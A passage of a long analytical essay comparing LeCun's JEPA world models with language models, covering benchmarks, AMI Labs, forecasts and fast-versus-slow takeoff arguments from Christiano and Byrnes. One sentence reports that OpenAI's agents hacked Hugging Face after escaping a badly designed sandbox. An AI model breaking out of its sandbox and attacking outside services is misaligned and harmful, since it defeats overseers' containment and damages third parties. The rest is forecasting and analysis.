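| Verified | Odyssey-3 Pro | 3 seconds of film | 66.1 | One run, one of eight videos selected per task |
| Verified | Odyssey-3 Pro | 3 seconds of film | 63.4 | Average of four runs, no selection |
| Verified | *StrucPhysVideo* | One frame | 45.5 | Best of 17 models in September 2026 |
| Original | MAGI-1 | 3 seconds of film | 56.3 | No selection |
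| Original | MAGI-1 with V-JEPA 2 | 3 seconds of film | 62.6 | V-JEPA 2 steers and selects |
| Original | Sora 2 | One frame | 42.3 | No selection |
| Original | Sora 2 with V-JEPA 2 | One frame | 46.4 | V-JEPA 2 selects one of 16 |

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The corrections changed more than half of the tests and the ranking of the six models that Rädsch and colleagues checked. Another benchmark, *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), measures quantities such as positions and angles in generated clips to see whether they obey physical laws. Across 40 tasks, the eight video models tested were better at keeping a scene coherent than at getting the physics right.

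These tests reward one accurate video, so they don't address LeCun's point about the range of possible outcomes. Jon Sadeghi of Odyssey does so with dice, roulette wheels and similar scenes in which the correct odds are known. Sadeghi (2026), in *Introducing CaliBench*, had six leading video models generate 32 clips of each of nine scenes, then compared the outcomes with the true odds, using

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

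where $p_i$ is the model's frequency for outcome $i$ and $q_i$ the true one. Zero is perfect. Veo 3.1 produced the same face of the die every time, which gives $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{5}{6} + 5 \times \frac{1}{6}\right) \approx 0.83$, the worst possible result for a fair die. Most models favoured a few outcomes far too heavily. Odyssey left its own models out of the comparison, so nobody can tell from it whether they do better.

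A robot that practised in such a simulation might never see the one push in fifty that tips the cup over. CaliBench therefore supports LeCun's complaint about single plausible clips. But a JEPA that makes one deterministic prediction can't represent the odds of a die roll either, so the result is not an argument for today's JEPAs.

### A JEPA as judge

The best evidence that embeddings capture physics which video generators neglect comes from combining the two. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, used V-JEPA 2 to judge clips from other models. V-JEPA 2 receives the first frames of a stretch of generated video and predicts the embedding of the rest, $\hat z$. The program then encodes the frames that the generator actually drew, which gives $z$, and computes

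$$\cos(\hat z, z) = \frac{\hat z \cdot z}{\|\hat z\|\,\|z\|}.$$

A clip of a cup sliding to a stop should score higher than one in which the cup vanishes halfway. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 clips raised Sora 2's result from 42.30 to 46.43 and that of another generator, Wan 2.2, from 38.26 to 44.39.

V-JEPA 2 was much better at finding accurate clips than the other judges tested. With Sora 2, selection by VideoMAE, a network trained to reconstruct pixels, added only 0.64 points. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, added 0.24, and its predecessor lowered the score by 3.61. The gains from V-JEPA 2's selection show that the generators could already produce more accurate clips than they usually did. Using V-JEPA 2 to steer the generation, without selection, made almost no difference when the model started from one frame. The method therefore uses 16 clips' worth of computation for each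 one it keeps.

### Robot control

The results for robots come mostly from the companies themselves. Nvidia says that when it wrote its technical report, a further-trained Cosmos 3 ranked first on RoboArena, which compares policies on physical robots. IT-Online's *NVIDIA launches open frontier foundation model for physical AI* (2026) limits the claim to open models. Either ranking would be a big change from the earlier Cosmos that failed every attempt to grasp a cup in 2025, but the two systems work differently. The earlier one searched through predicted videos for a good action, while Cosmos 3 can output movements directly.

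Odyssey trains a separate controller for each use, which translates the world model's predictions into commands. The company says its robot arms needed only a few dozen hours of demonstrations and recovered from failed grasps, although the demonstrations included no failed grasps. It also says its humanoid controller kept working under changed lighting when standard vision-language-action models failed. If independent laboratories confirm these results, they would be good evidence for learning to predict before learning to act. For now these are demos, without the repeated trials that made the V-JEPA 2-AC results informative. The public preview of Odyssey-3 offers only interactive scenes.

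### Who is buying

The largest deal so far is the chipmaker AMD's purchase of World Labs. On 28 September 2026, AMD said it would pay $8.2 billion in shares, according to Sriram and Basil's *AMD acquires World Labs in $8.2 billion deal to bolster AI systems*. World Labs had raised $1 billion earlier in the year from investors including AMD and Nvidia. The purchase closed in November, and Li became AMD's chief scientist. According to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), her team will keep building models and will also advise AMD's engineers, so that new models can influence the design of its hardware.

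Odyssey is still independent. It raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion from investors that included Amazon and the venture arms of Nvidia and AMD, according to The Decoder's *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup*. The Indian Express reports that the electric-car maker Rivian has bought a simulation company, Third Dimension, to test self-driving software, and that Amazon is in talks to buy Decart, another maker of world models. These buyers want world models to improve chips and cars they already sell, so the deals are stronger evidence that the technology has commercial value than that it will replace ChatGPT.

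### The case for absorption

Google already has the parts of a combined system. Genie 4 uses Gemini Omni to make scenes look and behave realistically, while other Gemini models plan events. Gemini also "monitors and steers the scene" between the user's instructions, according to a Google DeepMind article quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026). In one robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a detailed plan for a task and passed each step to Genie 4 as a caption, and Genie 4 simulated the robot carrying it out. This is the reverse of LeCun's arrangement, because the language model chose the plan and the world model showed the result.

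Google DeepMind intends to go further in this direction. In its launch announcement, quoted by The Indian Express, the company wrote that "a promising path for future progress lies in hybrid world models", which would combine language models' reasoning with simulation in pixels. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shares part of LeCun's diagnosis. According to VentureBeat, he complains of "jagged intelligence" in systems that solve olympiad problems but fail at basic physics. His remedy is to build world models at a company that also builds language models.

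Other language-model companies also have relevant experience. In its 2024 report on Sora, "Video generation models as world simulators", OpenAI called scaling up such models a promising path to general simulators of the physical world. xAI's Grok Imagine Video ranked in the top two of the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested on the corrected benchmark, and Sora 2 ranked fifth.

None of this involves a JEPA, but it shows that these companies have the data, computing power and staff to train on video at a large scale, so they would be prepared to use a JEPA method if one proved useful. They could also obtain the method easily. LeCun and his colleagues have published their main ideas, Meta has released V-JEPA 2, and Balestriero and LeCun say that LeJEPA's core fits in about 50 lines of code. JEPA methods have already been added to existing kinds of model. In the work by Yuan and colleagues,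 researchers at Meta attached a JEPA to existing video generators without retraining the JEPA or the generators. LLM-JEPA did something similar for text by adding a second loss to a language model.

Rivals have copied a major advance quickly before. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, without explaining its training in detail. About four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and the method it used to train it. A JEPA that clearly outperformed language models would attract at least as much effort to copy it.

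Language-model companies could still fail to copy the advantage if it comes from the whole design. In H-JEPA's robot maze, most of the gain disappeared when the researchers kept only the top level's distance measure and planned at a single level. LLM-JEPA's extra loss helped weak models considerably but barely helped the strongest one. A company that added a JEPA loss to its usual training might therefore see a small gain and conclude the idea was overrated. To get the full benefit, it might have to let a world model choose the plan, which would mean rebuilding its product around a component its engineers had never relied on.

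Data could also be harder to copy than code. A competitor can copy a loss function from a paper, but years of motor logs from factories or hospitals may belong to whichever company signed the contracts. This protects a newcomer only if it gets the data first, and Google already has robots at Mercedes and a sister company that runs self-driving cars.

A company whose language models improve every few months also has little reason to move its best researchers and most of its computing power to an approach that trails on nearly every general test. LeCun left Meta to build his system elsewhere, even though Meta owned V-JEPA 2. The incumbents' reluctance would disappear once a rival's world model began winning customers, so it would protect a newcomer mainly while the newcomer's results were still unimpressive.

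Language-model companies will therefore probably absorb the parts of LeCun's design that work on their own, such as a method for scoring generated video, a better encoder for robots or an extra training loss. An agent that plans with its world model would be harder to absorb, but nobody has yet built one worth copying.

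## AMI Labs and the gradual climb LeCun forecasts

LeCun founded AMI Labs to build the kind of agent he described in 2022. He expects human-level intelligence to arrive slowly and world models to displace language models within a few years, but these forecasts may not both be right.

### Why he left Meta

LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, seven of them as chief AI scientist, and announced his departure in November 2025. He left mainly because he thought Meta and the other leading companies had all bet on language models and would reach the same dead end.

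Meta had also become a harder place for long-term research. Former employees told Fortune (2025) that FAIR, the research laboratory LeCun had set up there in 2013, had been "dying a slow death" as the company favoured commercial teams. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division.

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, dates from December 2025 and is based in Paris, with offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. Its website lists seven founders. LeCun is executive chairman, and the chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who used to run Nabla, which makes software for doctors. Michael Rabbat, who leads the work on world models, co-wrote the I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 papers at Meta. Saining Xie, the chief science officer, helped invent the diffusion transformer, a network design used in many of today's video generators, so AMI also has expertise in the approach that LeCun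 considers wasteful.

In March 2026 AMI raised $1.03 billion in a seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment. The Sociable puts the company's value at $3.5 billion before the round, and Sacra's *AMI Labs* puts it at about $4.5 billion afterwards, so the investors bought a little under a quarter of the company. Five firms led the round, including Jeff Bezos's investment company, and Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's venture arm and Temasek, Singapore's state investor, also took part. Knees and Holtermann report in *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (2026) that the people involved called it a "coconut" round because seed rounds are usually much smaller.

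AMI's first partner is Nabla. Smith (2025) reports that Nabla will get first access to AMI's models and hopes to use them in medical systems that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify. LeBrun remains Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist, so Nabla is not an independent judge of the technology. According to VentureBeat, the partners want to simulate busy, complex healthcare settings and reduce the mental load on staff.

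The company also says it wants to work in industrial process control, automation, wearable devices and robotics. Although LeCun thinks its technology will make ChatGPT's obsolete, Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* says that AMI does not aim to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic. It adds that LeCun has suggested Meta could become one of AMI's first customers.

### What AMI has shown so far

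AMI has said very little about what it is building. At the All In conference in September 2026, Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. Asked about products, he said AMI would talk about them when it was ready. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that he said in a later email that the company had no plans to announce products or dates.

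Even Alex de Vigan, who runs Physicl, a company that sells data to world-model companies, said he didn't know what projects his customers were using it for. Cadena 3 compares the situation to a "dark forest", in which everyone stays quiet because they can't tell who else is out there. A visible success would attract competitors, and investors are funding these companies generously enough that they don't need one yet.

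This seems at odds with the company's promise of openness. LeBrun said in March 2026 that AMI would publish papers and release much of its code, and on its website the company invites academic researchers to work with it. AMI could follow both policies by publishing its methods and keeping quiet about the large models it trains with them. Its scientists do discuss methods in public. At a machine-learning conference in July 2026, AMI's Pascale Fung argued that JEPAs have a structural advantage over generative world models, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁*.

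Many readers credit AMI with work that came from elsewhere. V-JEPA 2 and the robot planner built on it belong to Meta. LeCun wrote LeJEPA with Randall Balestriero of Brown University, and it appeared in November 2025, before AMI existed. LeCun is also still a professor at New York University, so a 2026 paper with his name on it isn't necessarily AMI's work. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) attributes a group of preprints from May 2026 to "his circle", a label that fits most of this research, including the planners with several levels and the November paper on counterfactuals. These papers show which methods AMI can draw on, but they reveal little about what it has done with a billion dollars, because their models are mostly small enough for a university to train.

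On the public record, AMI has a distinguished team, a great deal of money and one closely related customer, which is normal for a research company in its first year. So all the evidence on whether its approach will improve gradually comes from research papers and LeCun's own statements.

### What LeCun has forecast, and when

LeCun's most consistent forecast is that progress will be gradual. In his March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he said human-level AI was "not going to be an event". He expected that systems would take time to learn from video, acquire memory and learn to plan, and that the whole process would take at least a decade and probably much more. In November 2025, on a panel in London with his fellow Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, he again said it would not be an event, because abilities would expand progressively in various fields.

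He also expects machines to match animals before they match people. In May 2024 he wrote on X that researchers needed the beginning of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about controlling systems much smarter than humans. On the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* in December 2025, he said that in the most optimistic case, intelligence close to a human's, or at least a dog's, could arrive in five to ten years. He warned that researchers would very likely run into an obstacle they couldn't yet see, as they had many times before.

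LeCun's forecasts about language models are much bolder. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he gave the current type of language model a shelf life of three to five years. He said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use one, at least as the central component of an AI system. He made a similar remark at MIT that autumn, adding that world models would be the dominant architecture.

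In January 2026, LeCun made a nearer-term forecast, telling the Financial Times that "baby" versions of the systems he had in mind would appear within 12 months and larger ones within a few years. He named no test that a baby version would have to pass. The two-level planner that moves a cup without needing a person to supply intermediate photographs could count, on a generous reading. AMI itself had shown no such system by September, when Rabbat spoke.

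The table below lists these forecasts by date. The third-to-last row is an expectation about the company's business that the press reported when the company raised its money.

| Made in | Forecast or expectation | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | "Baby" versions of the new systems | By January 2027 |
| January 2025 | Language models lose their place as the central component | January 2028 to January 2030 |
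| Autumn 2025 | World models become the dominant architecture | Late 2028 to late 2030 |
| March 2026 | AMI has a product to sell | Around 2031 |
| December 2025 | Something near human level, or at least a dog's, in the best case | 2030 to 2035 |
| March 2024 | Human-level AI | 2034 at the earliest, probably much later |

Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) describes a public lecture at Sciences Po in Paris in which LeCun gave no new date. Two accounts of his view, both based on the Fortune interview of 1 October 2026, differ slightly. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, writes that world models should progressively overtake language models' dominant role. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* says world models will end up replacing language models. Both are journalists' paraphrases,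 so neither "progressively" nor "replacing" should carry much weight. Perfil also points out that LeCun now competes with the companies he criticises.

LeCun's belief in gradual progress supports his calm about safety. If abilities grow slowly, engineers can find dangerous faults in weak systems and fix them before building strong ones. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents were "totally preventable", including the one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test agents. He may be right about the cause, but gradual progress doesn't ensure that people use the time it gives them to fix problems. Language models had by then been improving in public for years, and a leading company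 still built a faulty sandbox.

LeCun also expects the economic effects to be undramatic. *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) reports his criticism of executives who predict sudden mass unemployment. Although that criticism concerns today's AI, it is hard to reconcile with a complete change of the underlying technology by 2030.

### Can slow progress displace language models by 2030?

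The most obvious conflict between the dates in the table is that LeCun expects world models to be dominant by late 2030 at the latest, yet AMI may not have anything to sell until around 2031. LeCun could answer that his forecast was about the field, not his own company. In that case, the systems that become dominant by 2030 would probably come from Google, Nvidia or others whose models mostly predict pixels, which he thinks is the wrong method.

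Slow progress in ability can still produce a quick change in the market, as it did with digital cameras. Kodak built one in 1975 that took 0.01-megapixel pictures, and for about two decades hardly any photographer had a reason to give up film. Film sales peaked around 2000 and collapsed over the following ten years. Digital cameras had been improving steadily, and around 2000 they passed the point at which most buyers preferred them.

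Film, however, had nearly stopped improving, and language models have not. To see how much this matters, suppose we measure both kinds of system by the length of task they can complete, and language models are ahead by a factor of $R$. If their task length doubles every $d_L$ months, world models can catch up in $T$ months only if their own doubling time $d_W$ satisfies

$$\frac{T}{d_W} = \frac{T}{d_L} + \log_2 R.$$

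METR estimates that language models have taken about three months per doubling since 2024, which gives 16 doublings in four years. Closing a thousandfold gap takes another ten, so world models would need 26 doublings in those four years, or one every eight weeks. If language models stopped improving today, world models would need only ten doublings, or one about every five months.

The factor of 1,000 is only for illustration, since nobody has measured the two kinds of system on the same tasks, and moving a cup differs from writing a program in more than length. But the calculation shows that LeCun's forecasts of a slow climb and of overtaking language models by 2030 can both come true only if language models more or less stall. He does expect this, but the evidence so far is against him, at least for tasks a computer can check.

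LeCun could also mean something narrower than full replacement. According to De Agostini, he described AMI's work in the Fortune interview as AI for the physical world, and therefore not about language. At Davos he limited his claim to the central component, which leaves room for a language model as an interface. On either reading, world models have a much smaller gap to close, and 2030 is at least imaginable. Both claims are less startling than "nobody in their right mind" suggests, and language models are also competing in robotics.

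### The missing parts

Much of LeCun's design is still missing, which is one reason to expect a gradual climb. Researchers have early versions of the encoder, the world model and the planner, but they have yet to build the long-term drives, the memory and, above all, the configurator. These are separate problems, and different people will probably solve them in different years. If each solution makes the agent somewhat better, outsiders will see it improve in steps.

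The weak point is the assumption that each part helps by itself. Suppose a journey to Paris requires five parts of the agent to work, each does so with probability $q$, and their failures are independent. The agent then arrives with probability

$$P = q^5.$$

If engineers raise $q$ from 50% to 70% and then to 90%, the parts improve by 20 points each time, but the agent's success rate goes from 3% to 17% and then to 59%. If four parts are perfect and the fifth doesn't exist, the success rate is zero. An observer who counted only completed journeys would see years of failure followed by a rapid rise, even though the researchers had made steady progress.

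Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Adding a second level to the V-JEPA 2 planner raised its success rate at picking up and placing a cup from zero to 70%, so a plot of that task alone would have stayed flat at zero and then jumped.

But a person can often do the job of the missing part, as the researchers did in 2025 when they supplied the intermediate photographs. A factory's engineers can likewise choose the goals and divide the work into stages. Early versions can then earn money and improve with use, as the gradual climb LeCun forecasts requires.

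This makes a gradual climb much more likely in factories than elsewhere. A household assistant, or a general agent that handles whatever its owner asks, gains little from having a person divide its tasks into stages, because someone who must do that for every task might as well do the task themselves. For these agents, the missing parts could just as easily lead to a long period with little progress.

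### Robot data and physical trials

Language models learned from text that people had already written and put online. No comparable supply of data exists for robots. Droid, the dataset that supplied V-JEPA 2's robot data, contains 350 hours of recordings, less video than YouTube users upload every minute. About 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year collecting it.

The physical side of the problem is also hard. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said in AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026) that picking up a mug involves the geometry of the scene, the movement of the hand and contact with the mug. He called this "much more complex than just predicting the next word in a sentence". Small errors in any of these can make a robot drop the mug, so engineers have to test on real hardware.

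Such tests take time. If a robot fails with probability $f$ on each attempt, the chance that it gets through $n$ attempts without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts, engineers need a run of

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

attempts without a single failure. At two minutes each, that keeps one arm busy for about 100 hours, and someone has to put the cup back every time. The result applies to one task and one version of the model. A laboratory can give a language model 3,000 programming problems overnight and have a computer mark the answers.

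So there are good reasons to think that world models for robots will improve more slowly than chatbots did. But companies can reduce these delays by spending more. A hundred arms would finish the same test in an hour, and a company with a billion dollars can afford them. Progress would then be limited by money and by the variety of places where the robots work, since a fleet in one warehouse doesn't provide that variety.

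World models may also remove much of the data shortage. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* describes collecting enough real-world data as "a combination of impossible and expensive", and treats simulated worlds as the simpler option. In their *Runway* essay, Germanidis and his co-writer argue that models can learn mostly from ordinary video, since robot data is limited but video is practically infinite. Runway first trains a model on video, then lets robot makers adapt it to their own machines. It released one such model, Praxis-1, on 30 September 2026 and is working with Standard Bots to run it on that company's robot arms. Germanidis is Runway's co-chief executive and Runway sponsored the newsletter, so the argument also promotes the company's product.

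V-JEPA 2 provides some independent support, since it needed very little robot data after its video training to become a working planner. If that holds for harder tasks, a better video model could turn a modest number of robot recordings into a large improvement within months. It might not hold, because video doesn't record how hard a hand was pressing, and the long robot recordings that hierarchical planners need are the scarcest kind.

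None of this applies to the boldest version of LeCun's claim, that a JEPA could replace language models at programming or drafting contracts. For those tasks it would learn from text, which is plentiful, and researchers could test it on a computer, so if a method for this existed, robots would not slow its progress.

### The record so far

The published prototypes have improved gradually, as LeCun forecasts. The image model of 2023 led to video encoders, then to a planner that could move a cup with human help, and then to planners that set their own subgoals. Most of the gains were moderate, and each built on methods that were already public. If the next three years resemble the last three, robots will be able to do more short tasks but still won't be able to run a kitchen.

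This record is difficult to turn into a forecast, though, because the researchers keep changing the test. They scored the encoders on recognising actions and the planners on tasks with T-shaped blocks, mazes and cups, and no single measure covers the models from I-JEPA to the planners of 2026. For language models, METR's series shows a doubling that readers can examine and dispute. Without a similar series for JEPAs, readers can tell that the models have improved but can't roughly estimate when they will be good enough, which is the estimate that makes a gradual climb useful as a warning.

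Papers also give a flattering picture of progress, because researchers publish methods that work, on tasks where they work, and highlight the improvement over last year's methods. Tech Times wrote of the May 2026 preprints that current models "stay brittle". The design could keep improving on small tasks and still stall as soon as scenes get complicated, in which case it would not reach the level of language models.

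AMI's secrecy creates another difficulty, because the idea of a gradual climb requires that outsiders can watch it. If the company trained a much larger model and kept it private until it was impressive, its staff might see two years of steady improvement while outsiders saw nothing and were then surprised. The plan to publish papers helps, since other laboratories could reproduce the methods on a small scale. It would help much more if AMI also published its largest models' scores on a fixed set of tasks.

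### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes the most general argument for a climb in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an AI system that transforms the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one. That system will already be very valuable, so people will use it widely, and the world will have begun to change before the better one arrives. Applied to LeCun's project, the argument implies that a system nearly as good as language models should come first, then a world model a little ahead of them, then one far ahead.

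Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Most people would consider that fast, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent years. His argument is about continuity, so it doesn't support LeCun's view that the process will take decades.

Christiano's story also needs some adjustment before it fits a successor technology. In it, the slightly worse system is valuable because nothing else can do its job. But a world model nearly as good as Claude at office work would be worth very little, because customers already have Claude. It would win almost no users until it was better, and then it might win a great many, as digital cameras did. Researchers would know about the weaker versions, but people watching sales and headlines would get little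 warning. A mediocre world model would find buyers only where language models do poorly, as they might with unfamiliar objects on a wet table.

The argument for a gradual climb is more convincing when many people are trying to build the same thing, because each new version is then likely to be only a small step beyond the last. Many people now work on world models in general. AP describes a growing number of entrepreneurs turning to them, including Louis Castricato, who left a doctorate on language models to found a company called Overworld because he felt that only applications remained. Far fewer people work on JEPAs, and fewer still on the complete 2022 design. With only a handful of teams, one could plausibly make a large advance before anyone else had published the smaller ones.

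Christiano considers whether a single missing ingredient, a "secret sauce", could turn a useless system into a transformative one. He replies that technologies have rarely developed this way and that he sees no reason for AI to be an exception. That is a sensible starting assumption, and it should lower anyone's confidence that inventing the configurator would suddenly make everything else work. LeCun's design is somewhat unusual because he specified the parts in advance and there is no known method for one of the most important. The first configurator would also probably be bad, and one that could get an agent through half of its errands would count as a slightly worse version in Christiano's sense.

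Animals are the hardest case for both men. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, apart from size, and their lines separated only about six million years ago, yet only humans build cities. This suggests that a small improvement in the mechanisms behind intelligence can have an enormous effect. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so they were under no pressure to use what ability they had. Engineers tune every version of an AI system to be useful, and would get far more out of a chimpanzee's level of ability than chimpanzees do.

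LeCun's forecast has the same problem, but more severely. On the podcast in December 2025, he said that reaching a dog's level was the hardest part, because a system at that level would already have most of the ingredients of human intelligence. If so, most of the slow progress he expects would come before machines reach that level, while they are useful in warehouses but no threat to ChatGPT. Getting from there to human level could then take less time, especially for engineers who already have language models to supply the language.

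## The case for a sudden overtaking

LeCun expects gradual progress, but others argue that once a successor worked at all, it would overtake language models within a year or two. They say the missing algorithm may be simple, the chips to run it already exist, language models could help find it, and new techniques have taken over quickly before.

### A simple core, found late

Steven Byrnes, who also criticised LeCun's cost module, makes the boldest version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. His evidence is the human brain, whose cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with a similar layout. He thinks these units all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design has to fit in the human genome, which is small, yet it enabled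 people to invent farming, science and rockets.

Byrnes expects such an algorithm to look unimpressive until late. Researchers would try incomplete versions on toy problems, but language models already do so much that few people would notice the algorithm until it could do something they can't. He guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. In the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast based on language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects it to take two calendar years at most, and thinks a single training run might be enough.

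His reason is that language models get much of their ability by imitating text, which makes them useful early but leaves it unclear how they can go far beyond existing human knowledge. A system that learns without imitation has to work everything out for itself. By the time it can do useful intellectual work, it has already overcome the obstacles that might have stopped it from going further.

Board games show how fast this can look. A long reply posted under Byrnes's essay gives figures for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about 2,400, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat better than the best. Under the usual rating formula, the earlier version's expected score per game against the later one would be

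$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(4000-2400)/400}} \approx 0.0001,$$

or about one win in 10,000 games.

But the reply points out that computers took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and that earlier programs had come fairly close to the best humans using imitation and human rules of thumb. Only the final training run was sudden. According to the reply, any new kind of AI would probably develop gradually too. Someone would first build a version that needed far more computation than a brain, combine it with language models, and improve it over time. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. A 30-page guide could explain how modern language models work, but getting them to their present level took years.

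Byrnes answers that something specific would have to slow the new algorithm down after it becomes impressive, and he can't see what. The reply suggests that the search for efficiency could slow it down, which seems plausible because the first working version of a technology is rarely a good one. Even so, this is an argument for several visible stages, which could still follow each other within a few years.

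### Does JEPA fit the description?

Parts of Byrnes's description match JEPA, though his essay doesn't name it. A JEPA learns by predicting what it observes instead of imitating what people write. Its core is short, and LeWM, the small planner that pushes blocks in simulation, trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. Byrnes expects the path to pass through "researchers playing with toy models" who publish their work online, which fairly describes most JEPA research.

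Other parts of LeCun's approach don't match what Byrnes expects. LeCun's design has six modules, several of them missing or rudimentary, so no single discovery would complete it. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, whereas Byrnes expects an algorithm that learns about as efficiently as a person. He also expects it to keep learning as it works, while the best JEPA robot planner uses a frozen encoder. JEPAs could be a step towards the core he describes, but nothing published so far resembles it.

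Byrnes's timeline doesn't support LeCun's prediction either. In 2025 Byrnes wrote that superintelligence was "probably 5 to 25 years" away and doubted it would come sooner. Even if JEPA turned out to be the right approach, his estimate would place the sudden change between 2030 and 2050. Most of that range falls after the date by which LeCun expects language models to have been displaced.

Byrnes clarified his view of language models in a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, where he regrets the word "plateau". Each new version of the chess engine Stockfish crushes the last, he writes, but none of them will take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things and always lack others that matter more. If so, a successor could overtake them while they were still improving, but at first it would lead only on the tasks they are bad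 at. To replace them fully, it would still have to match them at programming and prose.

### Chips and video that already exist

Language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and Byrnes argues that a successor could develop faster. Part of those five years went into building huge data centres and training a large pool of experts, and developers of a new approach would start with both. V-JEPA 2 already runs on the same kind of chip as a language model and uses the same basic network design, the transformer.

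The existing capacity is very large. According to a Financial Times count, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, most of it on data centres and chips. At that rate, they would spend as much as AMI raised in its $1.03 billion seed round in about twelve and a half hours.

Still, AMI's money would go a long way in a single experiment. Byrnes cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Suppose a modern processor performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. Then $100 million buys

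$$\frac{10^8}{2.50} \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, or nearly three times GPT-4's training. V-JEPA 2 needed about seven years of processor time, which would cost roughly $160,000 at the same price. With a tenth of its seed money, AMI could therefore train a JEPA with several hundred times as much computation as V-JEPA 2, without help from any of the four companies.

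Video is plentiful too. People upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, so V-JEPA 2's million hours equal about a day and a half of uploads. Google owns YouTube, which gives it an advantage over AMI that money alone may not remove.

Most of these chips aren't spare, however. Their owners use them to answer customers' questions and train the next language models, and would have to stop something profitable to free any up. They would probably do that only after seeing strong results, and by then they would be copying the new method themselves. A start-up can rent chips from companies it competes with, as Anthropic does from Amazon and Google, and Nvidia's stake in AMI might help when chips are scarce. But a start-up that wanted hundreds of thousands of processors would have to raise far more than a billion dollars and then wait for a data centre with room. Serving ChatGPT's users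 alone would take many of those processors, however good the start-up's model was.

Extra computation also helps only if the method improves with scale. Scaling up V-JEPA 2 improved recognition modestly and anticipation more. Nobody has published a JEPA trained with anywhere near as much computation as GPT-4, so a very large one could be a breakthrough or an expensive disappointment. More chips also wouldn't ease the shortage of robot recordings.

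If Byrnes is right, none of this matters much for the discovery itself. He thinks the new algorithm would reach human level with a thousandth of the computation that companies used to train language models in 2022. At the prices above, a thousandth of GPT-4's training would cost about $35,000. AMI could afford almost 30,000 such runs, many universities could afford at least one, and Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system. The spare-compute argument and the simple-core argument therefore predict different events. An expensive method would probably come from one of a few rich companies, and suppliers and investors might notice beforehand, whereas a cheap one could come from a little-known laboratory.

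### Language models that work on their own replacement

Language models could also speed up the search for a successor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

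JEPA research suits agents in some ways, because a small world model trains in hours and a simulator can score it automatically. The cost would also be manageable. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more. For a laboratory with 50 researchers working 250 days a year, the annual cost would be $30 million at the median rate and almost $290 million at the higher rate. AMI could afford the median rate for years, but the higher rate would use up its seed money in less than four years.

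A successor also needs new ideas, and most of those still come from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea came from a person but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

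Such a change could matter a great deal for JEPAs. Adding one loss took a planner from almost always failing to occasionally succeeding when little of the picture moved. An agent that tried hundreds of such changes a week might find several that would have taken people years to reach. An agent seems less likely to invent the configurator, because nobody knows how to score a partial success.

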